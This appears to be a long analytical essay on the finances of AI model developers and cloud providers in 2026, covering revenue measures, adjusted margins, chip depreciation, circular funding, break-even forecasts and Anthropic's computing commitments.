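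OpenAI may also exclude other costs, since it has published no reconciliation. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* warns against comparing the two companies' early 2026 margins for this reason. The warning is sensible, but only a very large difference in definitions could close a gap of more than 100 percentage points. To match Anthropic's adjusted margin in the third quarter, OpenAI would have needed to exclude another $12.4 billion, more than its revenue.

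### Run rate and earned revenue

Definitions of revenue also vary. Run-rate revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, though Augment notes that some companies annualize bookings, the value of newly signed contracts. Run-rate revenue is not a GAAP measure. Anthropic's amended prospectus includes a space for its end-of-October run rate, but Rijo found the space still blank on November 2.

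For a fast-growing company, the run rate is far above what it has earned in the past year. If revenue grows by a constant percentage each month, and *q* is the previous month's revenue divided by the latest month's:

run rate ÷ past year's revenue = 12 × (1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *q*¹²)

A company whose revenue grows tenfold in a year has a *q* of about 0.825 and a run rate 2.3 times its revenue for the year. If revenue triples, the run rate is 1.6 times the year's revenue. If revenue doesn't grow, the two are equal.

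Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate was $80 billion at the end of October 2026, while its revenue for the twelve months to September was $35.3 billion. Before the filing, Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) predicted that the gap between the run rate and audited revenue would be the most discussed line in the prospectus. Growth explains nearly all of the gap. Third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $67.8 billion, between Sacra's run rates of $65 billion for July and $80 billion for October, so there is no sign that Anthropic inflated the run rates.

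A run rate misleads readers who take it for a forecast or a contract. Most of Anthropic's customers pay by use and can buy less the next month. At the end of September, the company had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue that it had not yet recorded, about 17 percent of October's run rate. Annualizing a single month also multiplies any large one-time order or unusually heavy use by twelve.

The dispute over Rao's statement to a court that Anthropic's revenue exceeded $5 billion "to date" also came from confusion between revenue measures. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had a run rate of $9 billion, revenue for the year of $4.6 billion, and revenue since its founding of about $5 billion. Rao's figure fits only the last of these, and stating the end date in the court document would have avoided the dispute.

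### Sales through cloud partners

Many customers buy models through a cloud company, which keeps part of the price. Suppose a customer pays 100, the cloud company keeps 20, and the computing costs the model developer 40. The developer can record revenue in two ways:

| | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 80 |
| Partner's share, as a cost | 20 | |
| Computing | 40 | 40 |
| Profit | 40 | 40 |
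| Margin | 40% | 50% |

Under GAAP, a company that controls the service before the customer receives it records the full price as revenue, while one that only arranges the sale, or supplies a partner that controls the service, records its own share. The profit is the same, but recording the full price gives higher revenue and a lower margin. Which method applies depends on the contracts, so two companies with similar products can properly report in different ways.

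OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales as revenue, which explains a $20 billion discrepancy in reports of its revenue. In September 2026, many outlets reported that OpenAI had an annualized revenue of $70 billion. Axios then cited sources who said this figure had been adjusted upward to count partners' sales in full, as Anthropic does (*OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, 2026). Under OpenAI's usual method, the figure was about $50 billion.

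The $70 billion figure is better for comparing the two companies' sales. It lies within the range of Anthropic's run rates that summer and autumn, so customers were spending similar amounts on each company's models. But it overstates OpenAI's own revenue by 40 percent. The SEC staff specifically mention gross revenue as potentially misleading when GAAP requires the net figure, so OpenAI probably could not use the $70 billion figure in a prospectus.

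If partners' sales made up the same share of sales throughout the third quarter, booking them gross would raise OpenAI's revenue from $10 billion to about $14 billion and lower its adjusted loss from 109 to 78 percent of revenue.

### Groupon and WeWork

Groupon, which sold discount vouchers online, made large adjustments of both kinds in 2011. Its first prospectus featured a measure called adjusted consolidated segment operating income. In the first quarter of that year, the company had an operating loss of $117 million. It turned this into an adjusted profit of $82 million by adding back $19 million of stock pay and $180 million spent on online marketing to find new subscribers.

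Groupon argued that this marketing was an investment in growth, which it could reduce once it had enough subscribers. The SEC staff objected, and the company dropped the measure in August. In September it also restated its revenue. It had been recording the full price of each voucher, although it passed much of it on to the restaurant or shop. Counting only its own share reduced 2010 revenue from $713 million to $313 million.

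The office rental company WeWork went further in 2018, while it was still private. In documents for a bond sale to professional investors, it reported "community adjusted EBITDA" of $233 million for 2017, when it had a net loss of $933 million on revenue of $886 million. EBITDA is a common measure of profit that leaves out interest, tax, and the wear and aging of equipment. WeWork also left out the costs of marketing, administration, and developing new locations, so its figure was roughly what its open buildings earned from tenants.

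That number was meaningful. WeWork reasoned, much as Amodei does about models, that each mature building made money and the company lost money because it kept opening more. But WeWork still had to pay for its headquarters and for filling new buildings. In its 2019 prospectus it called the measure "contribution margin", which drew further questions from the SEC. WeWork withdrew the share sale that September.

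Anthropic's published adjustments exclude much less than either of these. Its adjusted result includes all computing, research and marketing costs except the stock pay of employees doing that work. The closest parallels to those two in the AI industry are informal claims that a company would be profitable without training costs, or that each model earns back its own cost.

### What accounting research has found

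In *The Predictive Value of Expenses Excluded from Pro Forma Earnings* (2003), Doyle, Lundholm and Soliman tested whether the costs left out of adjusted earnings are unimportant. They compared US companies' GAAP earnings with the adjusted earnings that analysts followed, and found that companies that excluded more costs generated less cash over the following years. The shares of companies with large exclusions also did worse later, which suggests that investors had overlooked this when the companies announced their earnings.

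Excluded items that databases classify as special, such as restructuring charges, predicted little. The other exclusions, which included more ordinary costs, were the main warning sign. This is a reason to be more suspicious of Anthropic's exclusion of stock pay than of its exclusion of fair-value charges.

The study covered years before Regulation G, and most of the companies in it were profitable. *Non-GAAP Earnings Disclosure in Loss Firms* (Leung and Veenman, 2018) examined loss-making companies under the newer rules, and its results were more favorable to adjusted figures. A GAAP loss is often a poor guide to a company's future, because it can come from one-time charges or from research spending that accountants treat as an immediate expense. The paper found that these companies' adjusted earnings predicted later performance better than their GAAP losses did. Companies with a GAAP loss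 but an adjusted profit also tended to do better afterwards than other loss-making companies.

Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, belongs to that group. On this evidence, Anthropic's adjusted profit is a better guide to its next few quarters than its net loss of 137 percent of revenue. But the finding is an average across many companies, few of which can have increased their revenue twelvefold in a year or had computing as their largest cost. It also concerns adjusted figures that companies had to reconcile with GAAP, so it lends less support to the figures OpenAI gives investors privately.

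## Results of other model developers and cloud companies

OpenAI and Anthropic are both unusually large. The Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, run similar businesses at a much smaller scale. SpaceX and Amazon sell computing to model developers, so part of what developers spend becomes revenue for these two companies.

### Zhipu and MiniMax

The figures below cover the first half of each year. The figures for Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) come from 李 (2026), *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%*, and 吕 (2026), *期内亏损收窄，智谱强调收入构成转变并回应算力储备与行业竞争*. The figures for MiniMax come from 卜 (2026), *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%*. Some of the 2025 figures are calculated from the growth rates.

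| First half | Zhipu 2025 (million yuan) | Zhipu 2026 (million yuan) | MiniMax 2025 ($ million) | MiniMax 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 191 | 954 | 30 | 117 |
| Gross margin | 50.0% | 26.4% | 12.1% | 17.9% |
| Research spending | 1,595 | 2,131 | 124 | 297 |
| Net loss | 2,358 | 2,072 | 402 | 358 |
| Adjusted net loss | 1,752 | 1,964 | 139 | 293 |

MiniMax's gross margin improved as it grew, which the company attributes to more efficient infrastructure. Zhipu's gross margin fell by almost half, mainly because its revenue shifted from installing models on customers' own systems, which had a high margin, to its API and related services. Installations brought in 85 percent of its revenue in early 2025, but a year later 86.5 percent came from the API and related services. The margin on the API and related services rose from −0.4 to 24.6 percent.

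At both companies, direct costs rose by about 80 percent of the increase in revenue, compared with 52 percent at OpenAI in 2025. The critics' claim that every sale adds to the loss therefore does not fit either company, but both keep much less of each sale than OpenAI does.

Zhipu's prices are also relevant to the critics' third premise, that customers would leave if prices rose. The company says its average API price has roughly doubled since the start of the year, while the number of tokens it processes has grown more than fortyfold. Its models improved over the same months, so this doesn't show that customers would pay twice as much for the same product. Zhipu's chairman told investors that the price of a given level of intelligence will keep falling, but that models able to do new tasks can still sell for a good price (吕).

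Zhipu also says that its inference cost per token has fallen by about 80 percent since the start of the year. With prices doubled, the cost of earning one yuan of API revenue should have fallen by 90 percent. A business that broke even in January would then have a margin of about 90 percent, far above the 24.6 percent that Zhipu reported for the first half. Some of the improvement may have come after June, or the cost per token may leave out capacity that Zhipu rents but doesn't fully use.

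Research spending is a much bigger problem than serving costs at both companies. Gross profit covers only a small part of it, although the share roughly doubled in a year, as it did at OpenAI:

| Gross profit as a share of research spending | Earlier period | Latest period |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, first half of 2025 and 2026 | 6% | 12% |
| MiniMax, first half of 2025 and 2026 | 3% | 7% |
| OpenAI, 2024 and 2025 | 13% | 29% |

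The gap between Zhipu's gross profit and its research spending still widened in absolute terms. Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) calculates that gross profit rose by about 160 million yuan while research spending rose by about 540 million.

Both companies have grown a lot since June. Zhipu's August revenue was about 900 million yuan, almost as much as in the whole first half, which gives an annual run rate of $1.6 billion. If revenue stayed at that level for six months, at the first-half gross margin, gross profit would cover two thirds of what Zhipu spent on research in the first half. MiniMax reached a run rate of $800 million in August, according to Caixin's *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年 8月ARR达8亿美元* (2026). By the same calculation, its gross profit would cover about a quarter of its first-half research spending. But research spending won't stay at the first-half level. In July, Zhipu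 raised about 31.4 billion Hong Kong dollars from a share sale, partly to train more models.

Each company's net loss shrank while its adjusted loss grew. The adjusted figures exclude stock pay and revaluations of financial instruments, and MiniMax's also exclude listing costs. At MiniMax these items fell from about $263 million to $65 million, so its net loss shrank even though its adjusted loss doubled. The adjusted figure shows the worse trend here and is the better guide to the business. Relative to revenue, however, MiniMax's adjusted loss fell from about 456 to 251 percent, according to 钛媒体's *MiniMax’s Enterprise Revenue Surges as Model Companies Chase Sustainable Scale* (2026).

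These results are weak evidence of what OpenAI or Anthropic can earn. In the third quarter, Anthropic took in about $184 million on an average day, more than either Chinese company took in over six months. Zhipu and MiniMax also charge less for most of their models and release many of them for download, so other hosts can undercut them. But the two companies' results show that a developer can have a positive gross margin without enormous scale, and that a small one can still be far from a profit when it is spending on research to keep up with much larger rivals.

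### SpaceX's AI segment

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, also owns the Grok models, the social network X and the Colossus data centers. Gerut (2026) reports in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that revenue in SpaceX's AI segment rose from $2.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $7.56 billion in the third. The whole company went from an operating loss of $143 million to an operating profit of $2.79 billion.

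Most of that AI revenue was rent for computing capacity. Anthropic apparently paid about $5.03 billion of it, or two thirds. Google and the developer Reflection AI also rent capacity. KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026) describes the segment as closer to a cloud provider than an AI lab. The rest of the revenue includes $538 million of advertising, subscriptions to Grok, and sales of the coding tool Cursor, whose maker SpaceX had agreed to buy for $60 billion.

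The segment's operating result for the quarter can be estimated in two ways:

- SpaceX's satellite internet business earned $2.37 billion, which leaves $0.42 billion for the AI and rocket businesses together. If the rocket business lost money, the AI segment earned more than that.
- Tunguz gives the AI segment's 2025 revenue as $3.2 billion and its operating margin as −199 percent, an average loss of $1.6 billion a quarter. Since the third quarter of 2025, revenue has risen by $6.7 billion and costs by $4.6 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). Starting from the average loss, this gives a profit of about $0.5 billion.

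A profit of that size wouldn't show that SpaceX makes money on its own models. If SpaceX earned the same margin on Anthropic's rent as Amazon's cloud business earns overall, about 39 percent, the rent would have produced $1.9 billion in profit, and everything else in the segment would have lost about $1.4 billion. SpaceX may earn more or less than that on its rentals, but the segment was making large losses before it began renting out its data centers, which also suggests that the rest of it loses money.

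The rent also isn't evidence that the AI industry as a whole is profitable. The $5.03 billion that helped SpaceX was a cost to Anthropic, so the payment would cancel out if the two companies' accounts were combined. That would leave the money from Anthropic's customers, minus the cost of running the data centers.

SpaceX's preferred measure, adjusted EBITDA, makes the segment look much better than its operating result does. In the second quarter, the segment had an operating loss of $1.26 billion but adjusted EBITDA of $1.15 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The $2.41 billion difference is nearly as large as the segment's revenue. Much of it is probably depreciation, the share of the purchase price of chips and buildings that a company records as a cost each year. Leaving out depreciation excludes a central cost of a business that rents out chips.

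### How long a chip lasts

When a company buys chips, it pays for them at once but spreads the cost in its accounts over the years it expects to use them. A longer period raises its reported profit in the early years.

Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of chips, rents them out for $4 billion a year, and spends $1 billion a year on power and staff. Before depreciation it makes $3 billion a year. Depreciation is $3.33 billion a year over three years or $1.67 billion over six:

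| $ billion | Profit in each of years 1–3 | Profit in each of years 4–6 | Six-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year write-off, chips last six years | −0.33 | 3.00 | 8 |
| Six-year write-off, chips last six years | 1.33 | 1.33 | 8 |
| Six-year write-off, chips worthless after three | 1.33, then a $5 billion charge | 0 | −1 |

If the chips last six years, the choice affects only when the company records its profit. The danger is in the last row, where the company reports a total of $4 billion in profit over three years and then has to write off the remaining $5 billion. It becomes clear that the purchase lost money only after the write-off.

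The choice of depreciation schedule matters more when spending on chips grows quickly. If the company buys $10 billion of chips in the first year, $20 billion in the second and $40 billion in the third, its depreciation in the third year is $23.3 billion on the shorter schedule and $11.7 billion on the longer one. If it bought $10 billion of chips every year, depreciation would eventually reach $10 billion a year on both schedules.

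Michael Burry, the investor who bet against the US housing market before 2008, is the best-known critic of long depreciation schedules. In November 2025 he argued that cloud companies were writing off equipment over five or six years even though AI chips have a product cycle of two to three. He estimated that this would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts that its customers write chips off over four to six years because the chips last that long. It said that A100s, released in 2020, were still in heavy use and earning well for their owners. Cloud companies can also move older chips to less demanding work, such as running small models, when newer ones arrive.

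Cloud companies disagree about how long servers remain useful. In January 2025, Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own estimate to five and a half years. Both estimates may suit the equipment each company uses, but the difference shows how much judgment is involved.

Rental prices in 2026 favor the companies that own the chips. Under terms published in June, Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX came to $5.27 per chip-hour, although many of the chips at Colossus were not the newest. In early 2025, an H100 typically rented for $2 an hour. At $5.27, a chip brings in about $46,000 a year. The server in Wickham's estimate, which contains newer chips, costs about $69,000 per chip, so that rent would cover the purchase price in 18 months, before power and other costs. An owner who can charge this much makes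 money even if the chips last only three years.

But these prices reflect a shortage. In SemiAnalysis's tests, the best GB300 setup processed 17 times as many tokens as the best H100 setup. If customers could rent as many GB300s as they wanted at $3 an hour, an H100 doing the same work would be worth only about 18 cents an hour, not much more than the cost of its electricity. The gap is smaller for other models and software, but H100s would still lose value. Old chips keep their value while new ones are scarce, so Burry could be wrong about 2026 but right about a later year when supply catches up.

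Amazon is an example of how much profit can depend on how long chips last. Amazon (2026) reported a third-quarter operating margin of 13.9 percent, the highest in its history. But over the twelve months to September, it spent $42.4 billion more on operations and equipment than it took in. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports planned capital spending of $220 billion for 2026, mostly for AI data centers. For every $100 billion of chips, a life of three years instead of five would add $13.3 billion to yearly depreciation, nearly a fifth of what Amazon's cloud business, AWS, earns in a year at its third-quarter rate.

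OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so these schedules hardly affect their own accounts for now. The schedules could affect what the two companies pay later, because a cloud company whose chips wear out or lose value sooner than planned has to charge more for the next ones or accept a lower return. Wickham's estimate of serving costs is fairly safe from this problem because it already spreads the server's price over only three years.

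### Gains on shares in a customer

Amazon is also one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. In the second quarter of 2026, it raised the recorded value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion, nearly three times AWS's operating income in the following quarter.

Under US accounting rules, a company can carry shares that have no market price at their original cost until the issuer sells similar shares at a different price. The company then revalues its own shares to match. Suppose an investor pays $1 billion for a tenth of a startup, and new investors later buy shares at a price that values the startup at $40 billion. If the first investor still owns a tenth, it records a gain of $3 billion, although it has sold nothing and received no cash. Anthropic's valuation more than doubled between February and May 2026, which is why Amazon's gain was so large.

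The gain is nearly the reverse of Anthropic's fair-value charges, and neither entry depends on whether Claude's customers pay more than they cost to serve.

Amazon reports these gains as non-operating income, which is not part of its operating profit, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). Net income alone can therefore easily mislead readers. In the next quarter, Amazon's net income fell by 2.4 percent from a year earlier, while AWS's operating income rose by 55 percent to $17.77 billion. Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026) reports that net income fell mainly because the third quarter of 2025 had included a pretax gain of $9.5 billion on Anthropic. Without that gain, and assuming a tax rate of about 23 percent, Amazon's net income would have risen by roughly half.

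Anthropic's shares now have a market price, so Amazon will have to revalue its holding every quarter. If the price falls, Amazon will report losses. Like the earlier gains, these losses will be a poor measure of how its cloud business is performing.

### Circular funding

Operating profit leaves out gains on shares, but it can still include money that came from the company itself. This happens when the company invests in a customer and the customer spends the money on the company's products.

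Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a model developer for a tenth of its shares. The developer spends all of it on renting computing from the cloud company, which spends $6 billion providing it. The cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue and $4 billion of operating profit. If the developer's value then triples, the cloud company also records a $20 billion gain. It has reported $24 billion of profit before tax, but its cash has fallen by $6 billion. Outside investors may have bought shares, but no one outside the two companies has bought anything else.

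The revenue in this example is genuine under accounting rules, because the cloud company did provide the computing. But it doesn't show whether there is end demand, meaning demand from the people and businesses that use the models. Manufacturers have long lent customers money to buy their equipment, and that works well when the customers earn enough from the equipment to repay the loans. The useful test is whether the developer's own customers pay it enough to cover its bills.

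Anthropic has passed that test so far in 2026. Its revenue was well above its computing bill and its operations produced cash, so in effect its customers, rather than its investors, have paid for the computing.

OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter covered less than half of its adjusted costs, and investors had to supply the rest. In 2025, Microsoft alone charged OpenAI more than OpenAI earned in revenue. The cloud companies that sell to OpenAI therefore depend on its ability to keep raising money.

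Anthropic's spending can account for only a limited part of AWS's growth. If its short-term computing came from SpaceX, Anthropic spent at most $4.9 billion with all its other suppliers in the third quarter. Even if all of that went to Amazon, it would be 11 percent of AWS's $46 billion in revenue and less than 40 percent of the $13 billion that AWS added in a year. OpenAI also rents from Amazon, so the two developers' combined share is higher.

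Money can also circulate through a model developer's customers. Cursor buys models from Anthropic and now belongs to SpaceX, which rents computing to Anthropic. When a startup spends its investors' money on Claude, Anthropic records ordinary revenue, but that revenue will disappear if the startup can't find paying customers. Anthropic's broad customer base protects it from the failure of any one startup, but not from a general fall in startup funding.

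The analyst Craig Moffett argues that the AI boom ultimately needs businesses outside the technology sector to pay for AI, EconoTimes reports. SpaceX doesn't disclose how much of its AI revenue comes from such businesses. Because it rents computing mostly to model developers, how much those developers' customers earn or save by using the models would matter more.

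## Forecasts of when the companies will break even

Anthropic is close to breaking even. Whether it gets there in 2027 depends mostly on how fast its revenue grows, because it has already agreed to buy much more computing. OpenAI is much further away. Including stock-based pay, it spent $2.35 for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. To break even four years later, its ratio of revenue to costs would have to grow by about 24 percent a year. If costs rose by 30 percent a year, revenue would have to rise by 61 percent a year.

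### How forecasters arrive at a date

A simple forecast starts with this year's revenue and assumes a growth rate and a gross margin. The company breaks even when its gross profit catches up with research and other costs, which grow at their own rate:

years to break even = log(other costs ÷ gross profit) ÷ log(revenue growth ÷ growth of other costs)

Growth is a multiple here, so 60 percent a year is 1.6. Suppose a company has revenue of 100 and spends 100 on research and everything else apart from serving, and that this spending rises by 30 percent a year. The time it needs to break even is:

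| Revenue growth per year | 40% gross margin | 55% gross margin | 70% gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.1 years | 1.4 years | 0.8 years |
| 60% | 4.4 years | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 40% | 12.4 years | 8.1 years | 4.8 years |
| 30% | never | never | never |

At a gross margin of 40 percent, a fall in growth from 60 to 40 percent delays break-even by eight years. Small changes in the assumptions can therefore shift a forecast by years, even when the forecaster has made no obvious mistake.

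The gross margin also determines how much money investors have to put in. If revenue grows by 60 percent a year, a company with a 40 percent margin loses a total of 272 before its first profitable year, while one with a 70 percent margin loses only 48.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Anthropic earlier aimed to break even in 2028. It made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 but lost money again in the third. Although it has not yet had a profitable year, it is well ahead of its plan.

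Outside analysts also underestimated Anthropic's sales. In June, PitchBook expected 2026 revenue of $35 billion to $44 billion. The company took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months and will pass $50 billion even if revenue doesn't grow in the fourth quarter. SemiAnalysis's July forecast of a third-quarter profit above $1 billion was correct for the adjusted result but not under GAAP.

OpenAI has underestimated its cash burn. Its 2026 revenue is likely to exceed its original goal of $30 billion by about $5 billion, but it now expects to burn $45 billion of cash this year, up from the forecast of about $25 billion it made in January. It had previously raised its longer-term forecast of cash burn by $111 billion.

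Revenue and costs tend to exceed forecasts together, because unexpectedly high demand raises revenue and also leads a company to buy more computing, often at a high price. Break-even depends on the difference between revenue and costs, which are both large, so it is harder to predict than either of them. A company that expects revenue of 200 and costs of 190 will make a loss if revenue matches the forecast but costs are 6 percent higher.

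### HSBC's estimate of OpenAI's funding gap

In November 2025, analysts at the bank HSBC estimated that OpenAI would still need another $207 billion by 2030, after counting the cash it would generate, its existing funds and the investments its partners had promised. They put OpenAI's cloud and infrastructure costs from late 2025 to 2030 at $792 billion and its revenue in 2030 at more than $213 billion, according to Fortune (2025).

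HSBC forecast how much money OpenAI needs to raise, not how much it will lose, and several of the inputs have since changed. HSBC counted about $17.5 billion of cash and similar assets as of mid-2025. By November 2026 OpenAI reportedly had $130 billion on its balance sheet, so investors have already supplied a large part of the money HSBC thought was missing. But OpenAI is also burning cash faster than it planned.

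OpenAI's forecast requires its revenue to grow by 57 percent a year, from about $35 billion in 2026 to $213 billion in 2030. To break even in 2030, the company would also have to keep its total costs from growing by more than about 27 percent a year. Between the second and third quarters of 2026 alone, its adjusted costs rose by 24 percent.

HSBC assumed that a larger share of users would pay for subscriptions and that companies like OpenAI would win part of the digital advertising market. Advertising revenue has grown quickly, to a rate of $3 billion a year, but the share of ChatGPT users who pay has barely changed.

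The best-known total for OpenAI's computing commitments is the plan Altman laid out in 2025, for $1.4 trillion over eight years. HSBC's model reaches the same amount by 2033. The contracts are hard to add up because OpenAI hasn't published how much of the plan it would have to pay for if demand fell short. The risk is much greater if most of it is binding than if OpenAI can delay or cancel half.

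Until it breaks even, OpenAI also depends on investors' willingness to wait. Blakeley (2026), in *OpenAI's doom loop*, writes that in September the company hoped to go public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and that it is now trying to raise money privately at $1.25 trillion. OpenAI needs $45 billion a year, so it can't easily go long without raising more.

### What a $965 billion valuation required

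In June, when investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, PitchBook calculated what the company would have to earn to be worth that much. It assumed that shareholders want a return of 12 percent a year and that cash flow grows by 3 percent a year after 2030. The standard formula is:

value today = free cash flow in 2030 × 1.03 ÷ (0.12 − 0.03) ÷ 1.12⁴

Anthropic would be worth close to $965 billion if its free cash flow were $133 billion in 2030. PitchBook's own range for that cash flow is $120 billion to $135 billion. PitchBook expected a mature Anthropic to turn 30 to 35 percent of revenue into free cash flow, so the company would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin of 40 to 50 percent. If the gross margin were below 35 percent, PitchBook thought the company would be worth only $180 billion to $290 billion.

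PitchBook's "gross margin" subtracts all computing costs, including training. A gross margin of 40 to 50 percent corresponds to between 1.67 and 2.0 on Anthropic's own measure, compute efficiency. Anthropic reached 1.72 in the third quarter, so it has narrowly met this condition.

PitchBook's cash flow assumption is harder to meet. If all computing takes 50 to 60 percent of revenue and free cash flow is 30 to 35 percent, only about 5 to 20 percent remains for staff, marketing, tax and equipment. In the third quarter, Anthropic's costs other than computing were 27 percent of revenue, even without stock pay and donations. To meet the assumption, those costs would have to grow much more slowly than revenue for several years.

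The conventional gross margin may be much higher. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, which would mean a gross margin of about 85 percent. He also reports $9.7 billion of computing and infrastructure for research. These add up to $12.1 billion, but Anthropic's total computing cost in those months was only about $9 billion, so at least one of the figures must include or leave out something he doesn't mention. The research figure may include staff. If serving customers did cost only $2.4 billion, Anthropic's break-even date depends almost entirely on its research budget.

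Stock market investors now expect even more revenue than PitchBook's calculation required. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that at the offering price of $83, Anthropic was worth $1.10 trillion based on the shares outstanding, or $1.51 trillion including every share it may still issue under its existing plans and notes. Scaling up PitchBook's 2030 revenue range in proportion gives roughly $395 billion to $515 billion for the lower valuation and $540 billion to $705 billion for the higher.

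Anthropic itself projects revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, according to Vested Finance's *Anthropic is spending billions to make sure AI demand never runs out*. If it meets that projection, its revenue would have to grow by about a third in each of the next two years to reach $345 billion, or by two thirds in each to reach $540 billion. A company can fall far short of these amounts and still be profitable, although its shareholders would have overpaid.

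### How a contract turns a variable cost into a fixed one

Computing is a variable cost when a company rents only the capacity its customers use, but it is a fixed cost under a non-cancelable contract, because the company pays for the capacity whether or not anyone uses it.

Suppose a company needs 60 of computing for every 100 of revenue, has other costs of 60, and expects revenue of 200 next year. It can rent computing as needed or contract for 120 of computing in advance. If it signs the contract and demand exceeds the forecast, it has to rent extra chips at short notice for twice the price. If demand falls short, it may be able to resell what it doesn't need.

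| Revenue | Result when renting as needed | Result with the contract | With the contract, after reselling spare capacity at half price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −20 | −80 | −50 |
| 150 | 0 | −30 | −15 |
| 200 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 250 | 40 | 10 | 10 |

The contract raises the break-even point from 150 to 180 if the company can't resell anything. But nobody can rent hundreds of thousands of chips as needed at the contract price. Anthropic's third quarter resembles the bottom row, where the company earns less than it hoped despite selling more than planned.

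According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Amodei said at the DealBook Summit in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of demand, so it expects demand to exceed the plan nine times out of ten. A company that follows this policy should run short of chips fairly often, as Anthropic did in 2026. But the policy depends on the accuracy of the forecast, and nobody has much experience forecasting demand for a product growing this fast.

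### Anthropic's commitments

On November 2, Anthropic put its purchase and lease commitments at $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. Eight days later it raised the total to $900.9 billion. The payments break down as follows:

| Period | Amount ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 70.7 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 380.9 |
| 2031 to 2045 | about 449 |

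Nolan reports that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. The public offering in November raised another $81.3 billion, and seven of the company's suppliers, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy $26.0 billion of shares alongside it. The total is about $254 billion before fees, which is enough for more than half of the payments before 2031, and money from customers has to cover the rest.

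The next twelve months are the easiest period to test. The $70.7 billion for computing in that period is 79 percent more than Anthropic would spend in a year at its third-quarter rate. If its other costs stay at $7.66 billion a quarter, its costs for the twelve months will total about $101 billion. Revenue would have to grow by about 17 percent each quarter to cover them.

Cape Fear Advisors calculated two paths for revenue over the same four quarters. If Anthropic keeps growing at its third-quarter pace of 47 percent a quarter, revenue comes to $193.6 billion, though the company would need many more chips to serve that much demand. If the growth rate instead keeps falling by two thirds every quarter, as it did between the second and third quarters, growth almost stops by next summer and revenue comes to $81.7 billion.

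On the slow path, Anthropic would lose about $20 billion. About $12 billion of that would be stock pay and donations, which use no cash, so the company could easily survive the loss. Some evidence suggests that growth has been faster. Sacra's estimate of an $80 billion run rate at the end of October is 18 percent above the third quarter's annualized revenue, about the increase Anthropic needs.

After September 2027 the contract payments average $117 billion a year. Keeping computing at 58 cents per dollar of revenue, as in the third quarter, would then require revenue of about $202 billion a year, slightly more than Anthropic's own forecast for 2028. If revenue stayed at October's rate, these payments alone would exceed revenue by almost 50%.

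Anthropic's customers have contracted to pay it $13.8 billion, about a fifth of what it must pay for computing over the next year. Kahn reports that Anthropic has started offering lower prices to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, which would narrow the gap but also lower its revenue per token.

### Will the business become heavier?

Critics argue that Anthropic's results so far are a poor guide to its future results, because the company had not yet begun to pay for most of this capacity. Zitron (2026), in *Exit Liquidity*, quotes the economist Paul Kedrosky as saying that the prospectus is "as good as it looks" for the business in its current form, but that the business is about to need much more capital. Zitron goes further and accuses Anthropic of intentionally misleading investors.

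The accusation is weak, because the more than $430 billion of non-cancelable obligations that Zitron warns about comes from Anthropic's own prospectus. Kedrosky's point is stronger, because Anthropic now plans to buy the chips and other equipment for some data centers, and these make up about 80 percent of a data center's cost, according to Tully.

If Anthropic buys $60 billion of equipment and writes it off over five years, its operating result falls by $12 billion a year, but its cash falls by the full $60 billion at the start. Its cash flow was better than its operating result in 2026, but buying equipment could easily reverse that.

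Leases will also add to Anthropic's costs. Its rent under an agreement with the chip company Broadcom comes to about $125.2 billion over five years, or $6.3 billion a quarter, which is nearly two thirds of what it spent on all its computing in the third quarter. Augment Pulse described a related deal in which the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged about $36 billion of debt for a separate company that would buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. The separate company would owe the debt, so Anthropic's own borrowing would understate what it has to pay.

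One reply from the companies and their defenders is that contracts follow demand. This was true of Anthropic in 2026, when it had to rent $5.0 billion of computing in a single quarter because its customers wanted more than it had arranged. Anthropic also tries to keep some flexibility in its dedicated data centers by securing the buildings and power early but waiting to order chips until it knows its needs better. Cape Fear Advisors found that about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments either depend on conditions, such as a supplier obtaining finance, or come with a right to terminate.

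However, only $4.3 billion of this conditional amount falls due before October 2027, so it gives Anthropic very little protection over the next year. The conditions also mostly concern problems at its suppliers. For instance, $34.9 billion of its commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda fails to lease a facility. Anthropic would then save the money but lose the chips, perhaps when customers want them.

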